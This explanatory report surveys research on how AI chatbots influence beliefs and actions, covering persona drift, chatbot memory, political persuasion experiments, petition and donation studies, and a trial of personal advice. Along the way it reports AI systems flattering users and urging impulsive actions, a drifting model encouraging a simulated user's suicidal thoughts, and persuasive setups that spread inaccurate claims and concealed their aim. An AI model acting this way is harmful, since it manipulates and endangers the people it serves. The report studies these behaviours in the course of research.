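# How AI Language Models Shape Human Behaviour: Influence, Dependence, and Whether AI Acts as a Parasite or a Prosthesis

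## How can a language model act on people?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot is a language model that a company has adapted to reply to what a person types or says. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them to answer questions, draft letters and write code, and also for company or advice about their own lives. Chatbots affect the world mostly through what these people do after reading and believing a reply, such as signing a lease or phoning an estranged brother.

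Language models now have a very large number of readers. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google counts a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta reported more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, which gives both figures, warns against comparing them with OpenAI's, since a monthly count includes people who use a product only once that month, most of whom a weekly count would miss. Many people presumably use more than one of these products, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

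### How developers make a chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in fragments of books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this training produces so much ability. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs something like the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, it needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. People wrote most of the training text, so a model that predicts it well can also imitate people well, including people who are comforting, advising or arguing with someone.

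After pre-training, a model already works as a crude assistant. The developer gives it a document written as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model fills in the Assistant's lines. Post-training then changes how the model writes those lines. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first trains the model on examples of ideal replies. The model then writes replies to a prompt, and developers rate them with a set of reward signals and update the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

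Preference training adjusts a language model towards replies that people, or a model that predicts people's ratings, score highly. It makes chatbots much more pleasant and useful, but it can also reward steering the user, because people sometimes like replies that serve them badly.

Post-training produces a persona, the character that the model presents in conversation. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They are unsure how complete this comparison is, and leave open whether the model has aims of its own apart from the character's. But the distinction between model and character is useful even if the comparison is only partly right, because the character can change during a conversation while the model stays the same.

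In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts. They had three openly available models play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. The main difference in that activity was how close a character was to the ordinary assistant, with roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical figures such as a bard or a ghost at the other. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Holding its internal activity within the normal range reduced the problem. The models were mid-sized and the distressed user was simulated, so the experiment is better evidence that personas can shift than of how often they do in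 commercial products. The pattern is still worrying because users may be easiest to hurt in emotional conversations.

Memory also lets a chatbot tailor its answers to a user. A model by itself starts every conversation with no information about the user, so the company's software has to supply it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has grown. In 2024 the system saved short notes, mostly when a user asked it to. In 2025 it began to draw on past chats through a background process, and by 2026 that process was compiling and updating a picture of the user across many conversations. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT produced a standard tourist itinerary. With memory, it planned the trip around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and the user's need for strong air conditioning. Users can read and correct a summary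 of these memories, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains how to turn the feature off.

### Speech as a form of action

Philosophers of language have argued since the middle of the twentieth century that talking is a way of doing things, which would mean that a chatbot acts even if it only talks. People use words to inform, advise, request, promise and command, and J. L. Austin and his student John Searle studied these uses as "speech acts". A passenger on a crowded train who says "You're standing on my foot" is literally describing where someone is standing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that the passenger most likely wants the other person to move.

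Austin distinguished between the words a speaker utters, the act the speaker performs in uttering them, and the effect on the listener. A speaker can urge a friend to shut the door just by saying "I urge you to shut the door". But saying "I hereby convince you" can't convince the friend, because convincing, like getting the door shut, depends on how the friend responds.

An example adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates the same point. A man goes shopping with a list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical, but the detective's list is supposed to match what is in the cart, whereas the cart is supposed to match the wife's list. Advice and requests work like the wife's list, since the world comes to match them only if somebody acts on them.

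Researchers disagree about whether chatbots perform speech acts at all. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) summarises arguments that language models cannot perform them, or can only make assertions. The usual worry is that a speaker needs beliefs and intentions to assert or promise something, and a language model may have neither. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that anyone with this worry can call what chatbots do "quasi-assertion", but argues that the label does not by itself make their speech an inhuman form of communication. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbot output has meaning and can be true or false.

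Whether a language model can assert anything in the full philosophical sense matters little for the study of influence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model with no access to a calendar that produces the sentence "The meeting is at 3 PM". The user relies on the sentence whether or not the model has asserted it. The dispute matters more for responsibility, because a person who vouches for something takes on a commitment, and it is unclear who takes it on when a chatbot produces the same words.

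### An example: whether to leave a job

Suppose that Dana, whose manager has twice passed her over for promotion, asks a chatbot whether she should quit. The reply offers sympathy, then explains that two refusals usually mean a manager has made up their mind. Dana had blamed bad luck and a tight budget. After reading the reply, she believes her manager has decided not to promote her, although the chatbot had only her account of what happened.

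The reply also suggests that loyalty is not a virtue when an employer does not return it, and that self-respect should matter more than a steady income. These are value judgements, so Dana cannot look them up as she could the state of the job market. She has two children and has always put security first. The conversation has helped her think if she now puts self-respect first because she has thought about it and finds that this better reflects what she cares about, but she may instead do so because it was late and the reply was kind.

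A language model's text can affect people who took no part in the conversation. Suppose an employee decides to give notice, and a chatbot offers to draft the email. She changes two words and sends it. Her manager reads it the next morning and starts looking for a replacement.

The chatbot never commanded Dana to do anything. She took each step herself and could have stopped at any point by doubting the claim about managers or ringing a friend. She may also be right to leave. A chatbot with memory could help or harm her more. If Dana had mentioned in March that her father thinks she never stands up for herself, the chatbot could bring that up in its reply, as a good friend or someone trying to push her might.

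### What sets this channel apart from earlier media

A chatbot writes its text for one reader and can answer that reader's objection a second later. Older media also change what people think and do, but a printed pamphlet or a radio broadcast gives everyone the same words, and a listener who thinks "but I have a mortgage" gets no answer. Recommendation feeds, which choose what each person sees online, adapt to the individual and keep a record of past behaviour, though they mostly select among things that other people have made. In Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals*, the anthropologist Nick Seaver describes recommendation algorithms as active participants in the making of taste. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, stress that language models adapt to prompts and simulate empathy, which makes the exchange feel personal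 and reciprocal.

Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, describe language models as prompting "back". The user's message shapes the reply, which in turn shapes what the user thinks of asking next. They also treat the conversation as a "choice architecture", an arrangement of options that makes some easier to choose than others. If Dana asks what she could do and the reply lists resigning, complaining and staying put, she may never consider a transfer to another office. The same feature can also help her, because she can ask for the case against resigning or the evidence about managers, which she couldn't do with a pamphlet.

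Human advisers also reply, adapt and remember, but a careers counsellor sees a limited number of clients, and different counsellors have different blind spots. The same few chatbot models advise enormous numbers of people, and Chaudhary and Penn worry that this could spread a single perspective across many areas of life. A change to one model can also affect many people quickly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had not intended this and began a full rollback three days later. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, going by the figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Central control spread the fault widely, but it also let OpenAI begin correcting it within days, which would be impossible with hundreds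 of thousands of separate human counsellors.

Chatbots can now also start conversations. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run continuously, monitor a user's connected email and calendar, and raise things without being asked. Mediasat reports that dots can also browse websites and make purchases, with the user confirming each payment. The AI therefore takes some actions itself instead of only suggesting them.

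### Influence, harm and help

Influence is any change in a person's beliefs, values or actions caused by an AI's output, whether or not anyone intended it. Persuasion is the narrower case in which a speaker, human or AI, has been given the aim of changing a person's view or action. A chatbot that a campaign has instructed to win votes is persuading people. Dana's chatbot had no such instruction, but it still influenced her a good deal.

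Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, though philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into those that see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has difficult cases. Guilt trips, for instance, seem manipulative but are often obvious to their target. Framing is another difficult case, since patients may be more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. The odds are the same, and a surgeon has to mention one of the figures first. Some defenders of such "nudges" conclude that choosing the frame on purpose is harmless. *The Ethics of Manipulation* argues that this doesn't follow, just as the unavoidable bumping on a packed train doesn't justify deliberately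 pushing a rival out of the door. In Dana's case, it would be manipulative to exaggerate how easily she would find work, or to make her doubt her own judgement so that she relied on the chatbot's.

Influence is not harmful in itself. Suppose the chatbot instead responds with questions about how many months of savings Dana has, whether she has ever asked her manager for reasons, and whether her contract ties a bonus to a date. She checks, finds that a bonus is due in six weeks, and writes to her manager to request a meeting. This reply also changes her beliefs, her plan and a message to someone else, but it does so through questions she can answer for herself, and she would probably be grateful for them later.

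The remaining terms describe relationships that build up over many conversations. A person is dependent on an AI if they keep turning to it even though it pleases or helps them less than before, or if they can no longer manage well without it. Someone who consults a chatbot every day is not dependent if they still get good answers and could manage well without it.

In a parasitic relationship, one side gains by drawing on the other over a lasting period and leaves it worse off, as a tapeworm does with its host. Applying the word to software requires a fuller test, partly because it is unclear what an AI could gain. In a prosthetic relationship, the AI extends a person's ability to pursue goals they endorse, and the person can check it, correct it or stop using it. Dana would be using a chatbot as a prosthesis if it helped her understand her contract, and she compared its explanation with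 the document and made up her own mind about the job.

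## How far can a conversation with an AI change opinions and actions?

Researchers test how persuasive a chatbot is by telling it to change people's minds and measuring whether it does. In a typical experiment, participants rate how strongly they agree with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with the AI for about ten minutes, and then rate the statement again. A randomly chosen comparison group either has no conversation or talks to an AI about something unrelated. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between their later ratings can be attributed to the persuasive conversation.

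Researchers report this difference in percentage points (pp), so a rise from 20% to 30% is 10 pp. On an opinion scale, an effect of 10 pp means that the average rating is ten points higher, say 60 instead of 50. The average can rise because everyone moved a little or because a few people moved a long way, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. For an action such as signing a petition, an effect of 10 pp means that ten more people in every hundred took that action.

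### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments so far are reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The AI moved people's ratings by 9.4 percentage points on average across the conditions.

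Part of this effect comes from the back-and-forth. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a fixed 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points further.

Bigger models were modestly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computation used for pre-training. How developers adapted a model after pre-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 percentage points, more than the 3.2 points that the researchers' trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

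The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the participant only the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 pp to the 7.3 pp that freely available models achieved without it. It raised the effect of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 pp, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 very persuasive conversations, but this had no detectable benefit.

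The result for small models is worrying because a company can put safeguards on a model it runs, but it has little control over one anybody can download. A group with modest resources could apply the same method to a free model and make it about as persuasive as a leading commercial product of the previous year.

Tailoring the argument to the individual helped little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also covered age, gender, party and similar facts. Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.4 pp on average, and no method added more than 1 pp. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, which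 conflicts with the Science result. Neither experiment tested the kind of knowledge about a user that a chatbot with memory can build up over months, so personalisation may matter more over many conversations than in one.

The instructions given to the model had a larger effect. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points. Some techniques that political scientists had thought promising did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out and exchanging personal experiences).

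### Many claims, some of them false

Instructing a model to use facts may work best because it leads the model to make more checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted these claims in each conversation, a measure they called information density. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that commercial developers had adapted.

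The claims were mostly accurate. An AI system with web access rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as more true than false, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the most persuasive set-ups were among the least accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version.

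The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions, personalisation and training would shift people's opinions by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, the AI made fewer than six claims, and 16% were inaccurate.

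The evidence suggests that lying does not make an AI more persuasive. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up. It made somewhat more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of pressing a model for more facts after it has run out of well-supported ones.

Asking for facts may not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same instruction in an American experiment. It cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 pp to 12.7 pp, while the other three models gained between 0.7 and 1.8 pp, differences small enough to be chance. A campaign therefore could not rely on this instruction to make every chatbot more persuasive. The broader link between the number of claims and persuasion has held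 up better, including in later experiments with human persuaders.

### Voters in three elections

People may be easier to persuade about a policy they have rarely thought about than about a candidate they have watched for years. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, tested whether a chatbot could change voters' views of candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

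The effects were much smaller than those on policy issues. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, and the pro-Harris one moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Czarnek said this was about four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Her co-author David Rand told Scientific American it was "not a huge effect", though a substantially bigger one than campaign advertisements usually have.

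Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced larger shifts. Canadians who had talked with a chatbot supporting the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, were 8.4 pp more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot had supported his Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre. This gap combines the effects of both chatbots. Carney's support rose by 5.0 pp among people who talked with his chatbot, which is the more relevant figure for a campaign assessing its own chatbot. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report double-digit shifts on the 100-point scale when the researchers tested a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters there probably had less settled opinions about psychedelics than about Trump.

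In Canada, a chatbot supporting Poilievre was also more persuasive when it could use facts. It raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. The same restriction made no clear difference to vote choice when the chatbot supported Carney. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to be truthful.

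These experiments recorded what people said they would do and did not track how they voted. A shift of two or three points could decide a close election if it reached most voters and lasted until polling day, but the experiments tested neither condition in a real campaign.

### Advertisements, debaters and canvassers

An effect of 10 pp is hard to judge without knowing what a human could achieve. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. In their immigration experiment, a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by 13.5 pp. Conversations with chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 pp across four models. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 pp, compared with an estimated 5.9 pp for an advertisement they had tested in an earlier study. Claude was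 the most persuasive model on both issues.

The chatbots had the advantage of more time with each participant. The median participant exchanged seven turns with the AI and received more than 600 words from it, whereas the advertisement lasted a minute. Most voters may give a campaign only that minute, but the comparison is still useful because it shows that newer models have become more persuasive than advertisements, on which campaigns spend heavily. A similar study of an older Claude model had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

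Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders who had the same amount of time for their conversations. Participants typed to either a human or an AI about one of ten British policy questions and were not told which they had. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers paid the human persuaders and offered most of them prizes of up to £1,000.

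The researchers compared how well an AI and four groups of people could change opinions in conversation. The first group was 132 ordinary people from an online survey panel. The second was naturally gifted persuaders, found by running a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and inviting back roughly the best tenth. The third was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held some 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI moved people's opinions by about 13 percentage points, more than any of the human groups did.

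| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two of their four studies, because averages could hide a few unusually persuasive people. The best persuader, a debater, had an effect of 9.9 percentage points, 4 points smaller than the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

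Some of the rules worked against the humans. Nobody could copy and paste, so a debater who had spent eight hours collecting evidence had to retype it in each conversation, and could not start until the other person had replied. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or a family doctor might do much better, as might a doorstep canvasser, who can smile and hear hesitation in someone's voice. The experiment shows that AI beats skilled strangers at typed argument, which is a growing share of political persuasion but far from all of it.

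### What happened when the AI had to slow down

Hackenburg and colleagues next tried to close the gap. They brought 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose to 9.7 pp, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI remained 4.1 pp ahead.

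The researchers then limited the AI's speed and message length. In the earlier contest, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. This time, they delayed each AI reply by around 92 seconds and aimed for messages as short as the debaters'.

Models are bad at writing to an exact length, so the researchers corrected the target each day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far, and *p* the share of planned conversations already completed, the next day's target is (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*). Suppose the goal is 51 words and the model has averaged 59 halfway through. The next target is then (51 − 29.5) / 0.5, or 43 words, which would bring the final average to 51. The slowed AI ultimately averaged 55 words, compared with 59 for the coached debaters.

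When the AI was held to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Conversations with the slowed AI had almost as many turns as those with the fast one, so people did not give up sooner, but the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These two ratings fell nearly twice as far as ratings of how well the AI had understood them or how much they had enjoyed the chat.

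Word for word, the AI was about as persuasive as the champion debaters, and it won because it could produce many more words. It therefore does not seem to have a rhetorical skill that they lack. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and once the researchers accounted for it, no clear difference between humans and AI remained. It is still unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the individual claims.

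This last possibility is uncomfortable because the participants were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones. Nobody has time to check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and few people would check even 12. In practice, the accuracy of a persuasive AI's claims depends on whoever builds and instructs it.

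### From opinions to signatures and donations

People can come to agree with a cause and still do nothing about it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore gave participants the chance to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the welfare of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition and pressed the button. The comparison group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Across two experiments, the researchers collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults.

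In the first experiment, people who had talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. In the second, which used newer models and instructions designed to produce action, the difference was 19.7 points.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 300 people in the first group sign after a neutral chat. An effect of 19.7 percentage points means that about 497 people in the second group sign after the persuasive conversation, or 197 more. If the AI puts nobody off signing, then 300 of the second group would have signed anyway, 503 still do not sign, and the conversation changes what the other 197, or roughly one person in five, do. The starting figure of 300 is made up, but any other starting figure would give the same 197 extra signatures.

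The first experiment also measured donations. After talking to the persuasive AI, participants gave the organisation about 8p more of a bonus that ranged from 50p to £4, and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep their donation there when offered the chance to switch charities. The researchers also let people raise money by clicking a button up to 100 times, a tedious task they were less willing to do than sign a petition. The persuasive AI increased clicks by only 2.3, and this increase depended largely on the child poverty petition.

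The effect of a conversation on people's support for the petition did not predict its effect on signing, either across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment or across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. In the first experiment, the instruction to give facts about the issue had almost three times the effect of other instructions on opinions, but about the same effect on signing. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points.

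The strategies that worked better on action focused on getting people from agreeing to acting. When the AI helped people make a concrete plan for when and how they would sign, the gain was 21.2 percentage points. Leading people through growing commitments, from a value they shared to a promise to act, produced a gain of 20.6 points, and an AI free to combine all the strategies reached 23.7. The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and explained this to participants afterwards. A campaign that did the same but never told people would be getting close to manipulation.

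The experiments could easily have missed a weak correlation, because one compared only 15 conditions and the other only eight, and the effects on signing in the second all lay within 7.5 percentage points of each other. The lack of correlation also concerns types of conversation, so it does not show that an individual's opinion has no bearing on what that person does. It does undermine the assumption that the chatbot that changes opinions most will also be best at getting people to act.

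The most likely explanation is that conversations change opinions in some people and actions in others. Imagine that Tom opposes letting asylum seekers work, while Priya has supported it for years but has never heard of the petition. A conversation full of facts about labour shortages may move Tom from firm opposition to mild doubt. His rating changes a lot, but he still would not sign. Priya's opinion has hardly any room to rise, but she signs as soon as someone asks her and shows her where. Hackenburg and colleagues found this pattern: the effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and the effects on signing among people who had. Further checks suggested that this was not simply because supporters had already reached the top of the opinion scale.

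In the American part of the voter study, Lin and colleagues found that the chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among people who had opposed the candidate being promoted, but raised the stated likelihood of voting among that candidate's own supporters, by 2.4 points for Harris's and 2.6 for Trump's. Political campaigners have long made the same division between converting opponents and mobilising supporters. The rise was larger among supporters who were not already certain to vote. In Canada and Poland this effect was less consistent, and it was mostly absent for Poland's right-wing candidate.

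A chatbot could affect an election or a public consultation without changing anyone's mind, because it can find people who already agree and get them to act. This effect on supporters deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of political influence.

The strongest evidence on money comes from the contest with experts, for which Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked by text with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more. The researchers had told the AI to explain what particular donations achieve, so facts can move people to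 act when those facts are about the action itself.

### What carries over to ordinary life

The effects fade. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted people from the contest with experts, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was too small to tell from zero. About four and a half months after the donation study, its participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave away.

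Earlier follow-ups found that more of the effect remained after one month. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the Science experiments, and about a third remained in the American election study. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter even if people forget it within months. Some of the effect also lasted most of a year after only 15 minutes of typing. None of these experiments tested weekly conversations with the same persuasive AI, which might sustain or strengthen the effect.

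Getting people's attention is a bigger obstacle. The experimenters paid people to take part, but outside an experiment most people do not want to spend ten minutes discussing electoral reform with an AI. Suppose a campaign invites 1,000 people to chat and 20 accept. If the effect on those 20 is as large as in the second petition experiment, the campaign gains about four signatures, compared with 197 if all 1,000 had accepted. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the long, fact-heavy conversations that worked best in their study are also the hardest to get people to sit through.

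*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments which estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. The two approaches were about equally persuasive, but traditional methods still reached large numbers of people more effectively. Newer models may be more persuasive, but it is less clear that they reach more people, because a better argument can't persuade someone who never opens the chat.

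Real campaigns usually have very small effects. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that text messages raised turnout in the 2018 American midterm elections by 0.25 pp, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people. This can't be compared directly with the 19.7 pp figure, because these were ordinary messages and voting takes more effort than signing an online petition. But the texts reached people who had not signed up for a study. An AI that could hold a conversation with even a small share of such people might do better than 2.5 per 1,000, though nobody knows by how much.

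The actions in these experiments also took little effort or money. A signature takes a minute, and participants donated from a £1 bonus they had just been given. The results therefore don't show that an AI could add 20 percentage points to the share of people who change their vote, get vaccinated or set up a monthly donation. But much of politics depends on small actions, and an organisation that has gained a supporter's email address can ask for more later.

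Field evidence is only beginning to appear. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. These reports do not show whether the conversations work. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomised experiment planned for Brazil's national elections in October 2026. It would test whether short conversations with an AI on WhatsApp, the messaging service that most Brazilians use, reduce belief in conspiracy theories and build trust in elections among people who distrust the electoral system. Researchers would learn more from experiments like this, run during a real campaign on an app people use every day, than from another large survey.

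In real politics, other people are trying to persuade voters too. Participants in an experiment hear one side for ten minutes and give their opinion straight away, whereas a voter who has just talked to one party's chatbot may see the other party's advertisement an hour later, or mention the conversation to a sceptical sister. If both parties use equally good chatbots on the same voters, their efforts might largely cancel out. Cheap persuasion could even help small charities and local campaigns compete with richer opponents.

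Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides had equal access to the models, the companies that supply them would still have an advantage, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. These companies also have the least trouble getting people's attention, since users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude start the conversation themselves, while a campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot.

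## Does AI shape people when no one has told it to persuade?

Most people who open a chatbot want help with something, such as a sore knee, a difficult boss or an overdue email. Even though nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them, it may still affect their actions, opinions and choice of words. This influence is harder to measure than deliberate persuasion because the chatbot advises people on different problems, so there is no single opinion or action towards which it pushes them all that a researcher could check.

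### Personal advice

The most useful evidence on advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The trial recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships, answered some questions about it, and then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants were randomly assigned to nine groups. Eight discussed a personal problem in the chosen area, and the ninth, the control group, talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

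In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had, but so did 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about their hobbies. The 75.6% therefore can't be read as the size of the AI's influence. GPT-4o apparently gives advice whatever the subject, since even the hobby conversations contained about four suggestions for every ten exchanges. The gap between the groups is 16 percentage points, which Luettgau and colleagues also describe as a 27% increase over the control group's 59.5%.

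Neither the 75.6% nor the 16 points measures how much the AI changed what people did, because every group in the trial received advice. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people with bad backs to walk more, and 75 of them do. If 60 would have done so anyway, the advice changed the behaviour of 15. Estimating that 60 would require a similar group that received no advice. The trial's control group received hobby tips instead of personal advice, and trying a new recipe is easier than confronting a manager. The 16 points therefore measure how much more often people reported following personal advice than hobby tips, and the true effect on behaviour could be larger or smaller.

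The answers are also self-reports. "Following advice" could mean seeing a doctor or going to bed early once. People may misremember what they did, or say yes because they think the researchers want to hear it. The control group corrects for this only if both groups exaggerate equally. The petition experiments described earlier avoided the problem by checking whether people had pressed the button.

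People did not seem to become more cautious when more was at stake, which is more worrying than the headline figure. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% still said they had followed the advice. An AI grader rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was, and this rating made no clear difference to whether people followed it. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase was small, but the chatbot had only questionnaire answers and basic facts about the person, far less than a chatbot with memory can collect.

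The advice did not make people feel better for long. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Participants who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but the same was true of hobby tips, so the quality of the advice may not explain the improvement. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both take advice and feel better afterwards.

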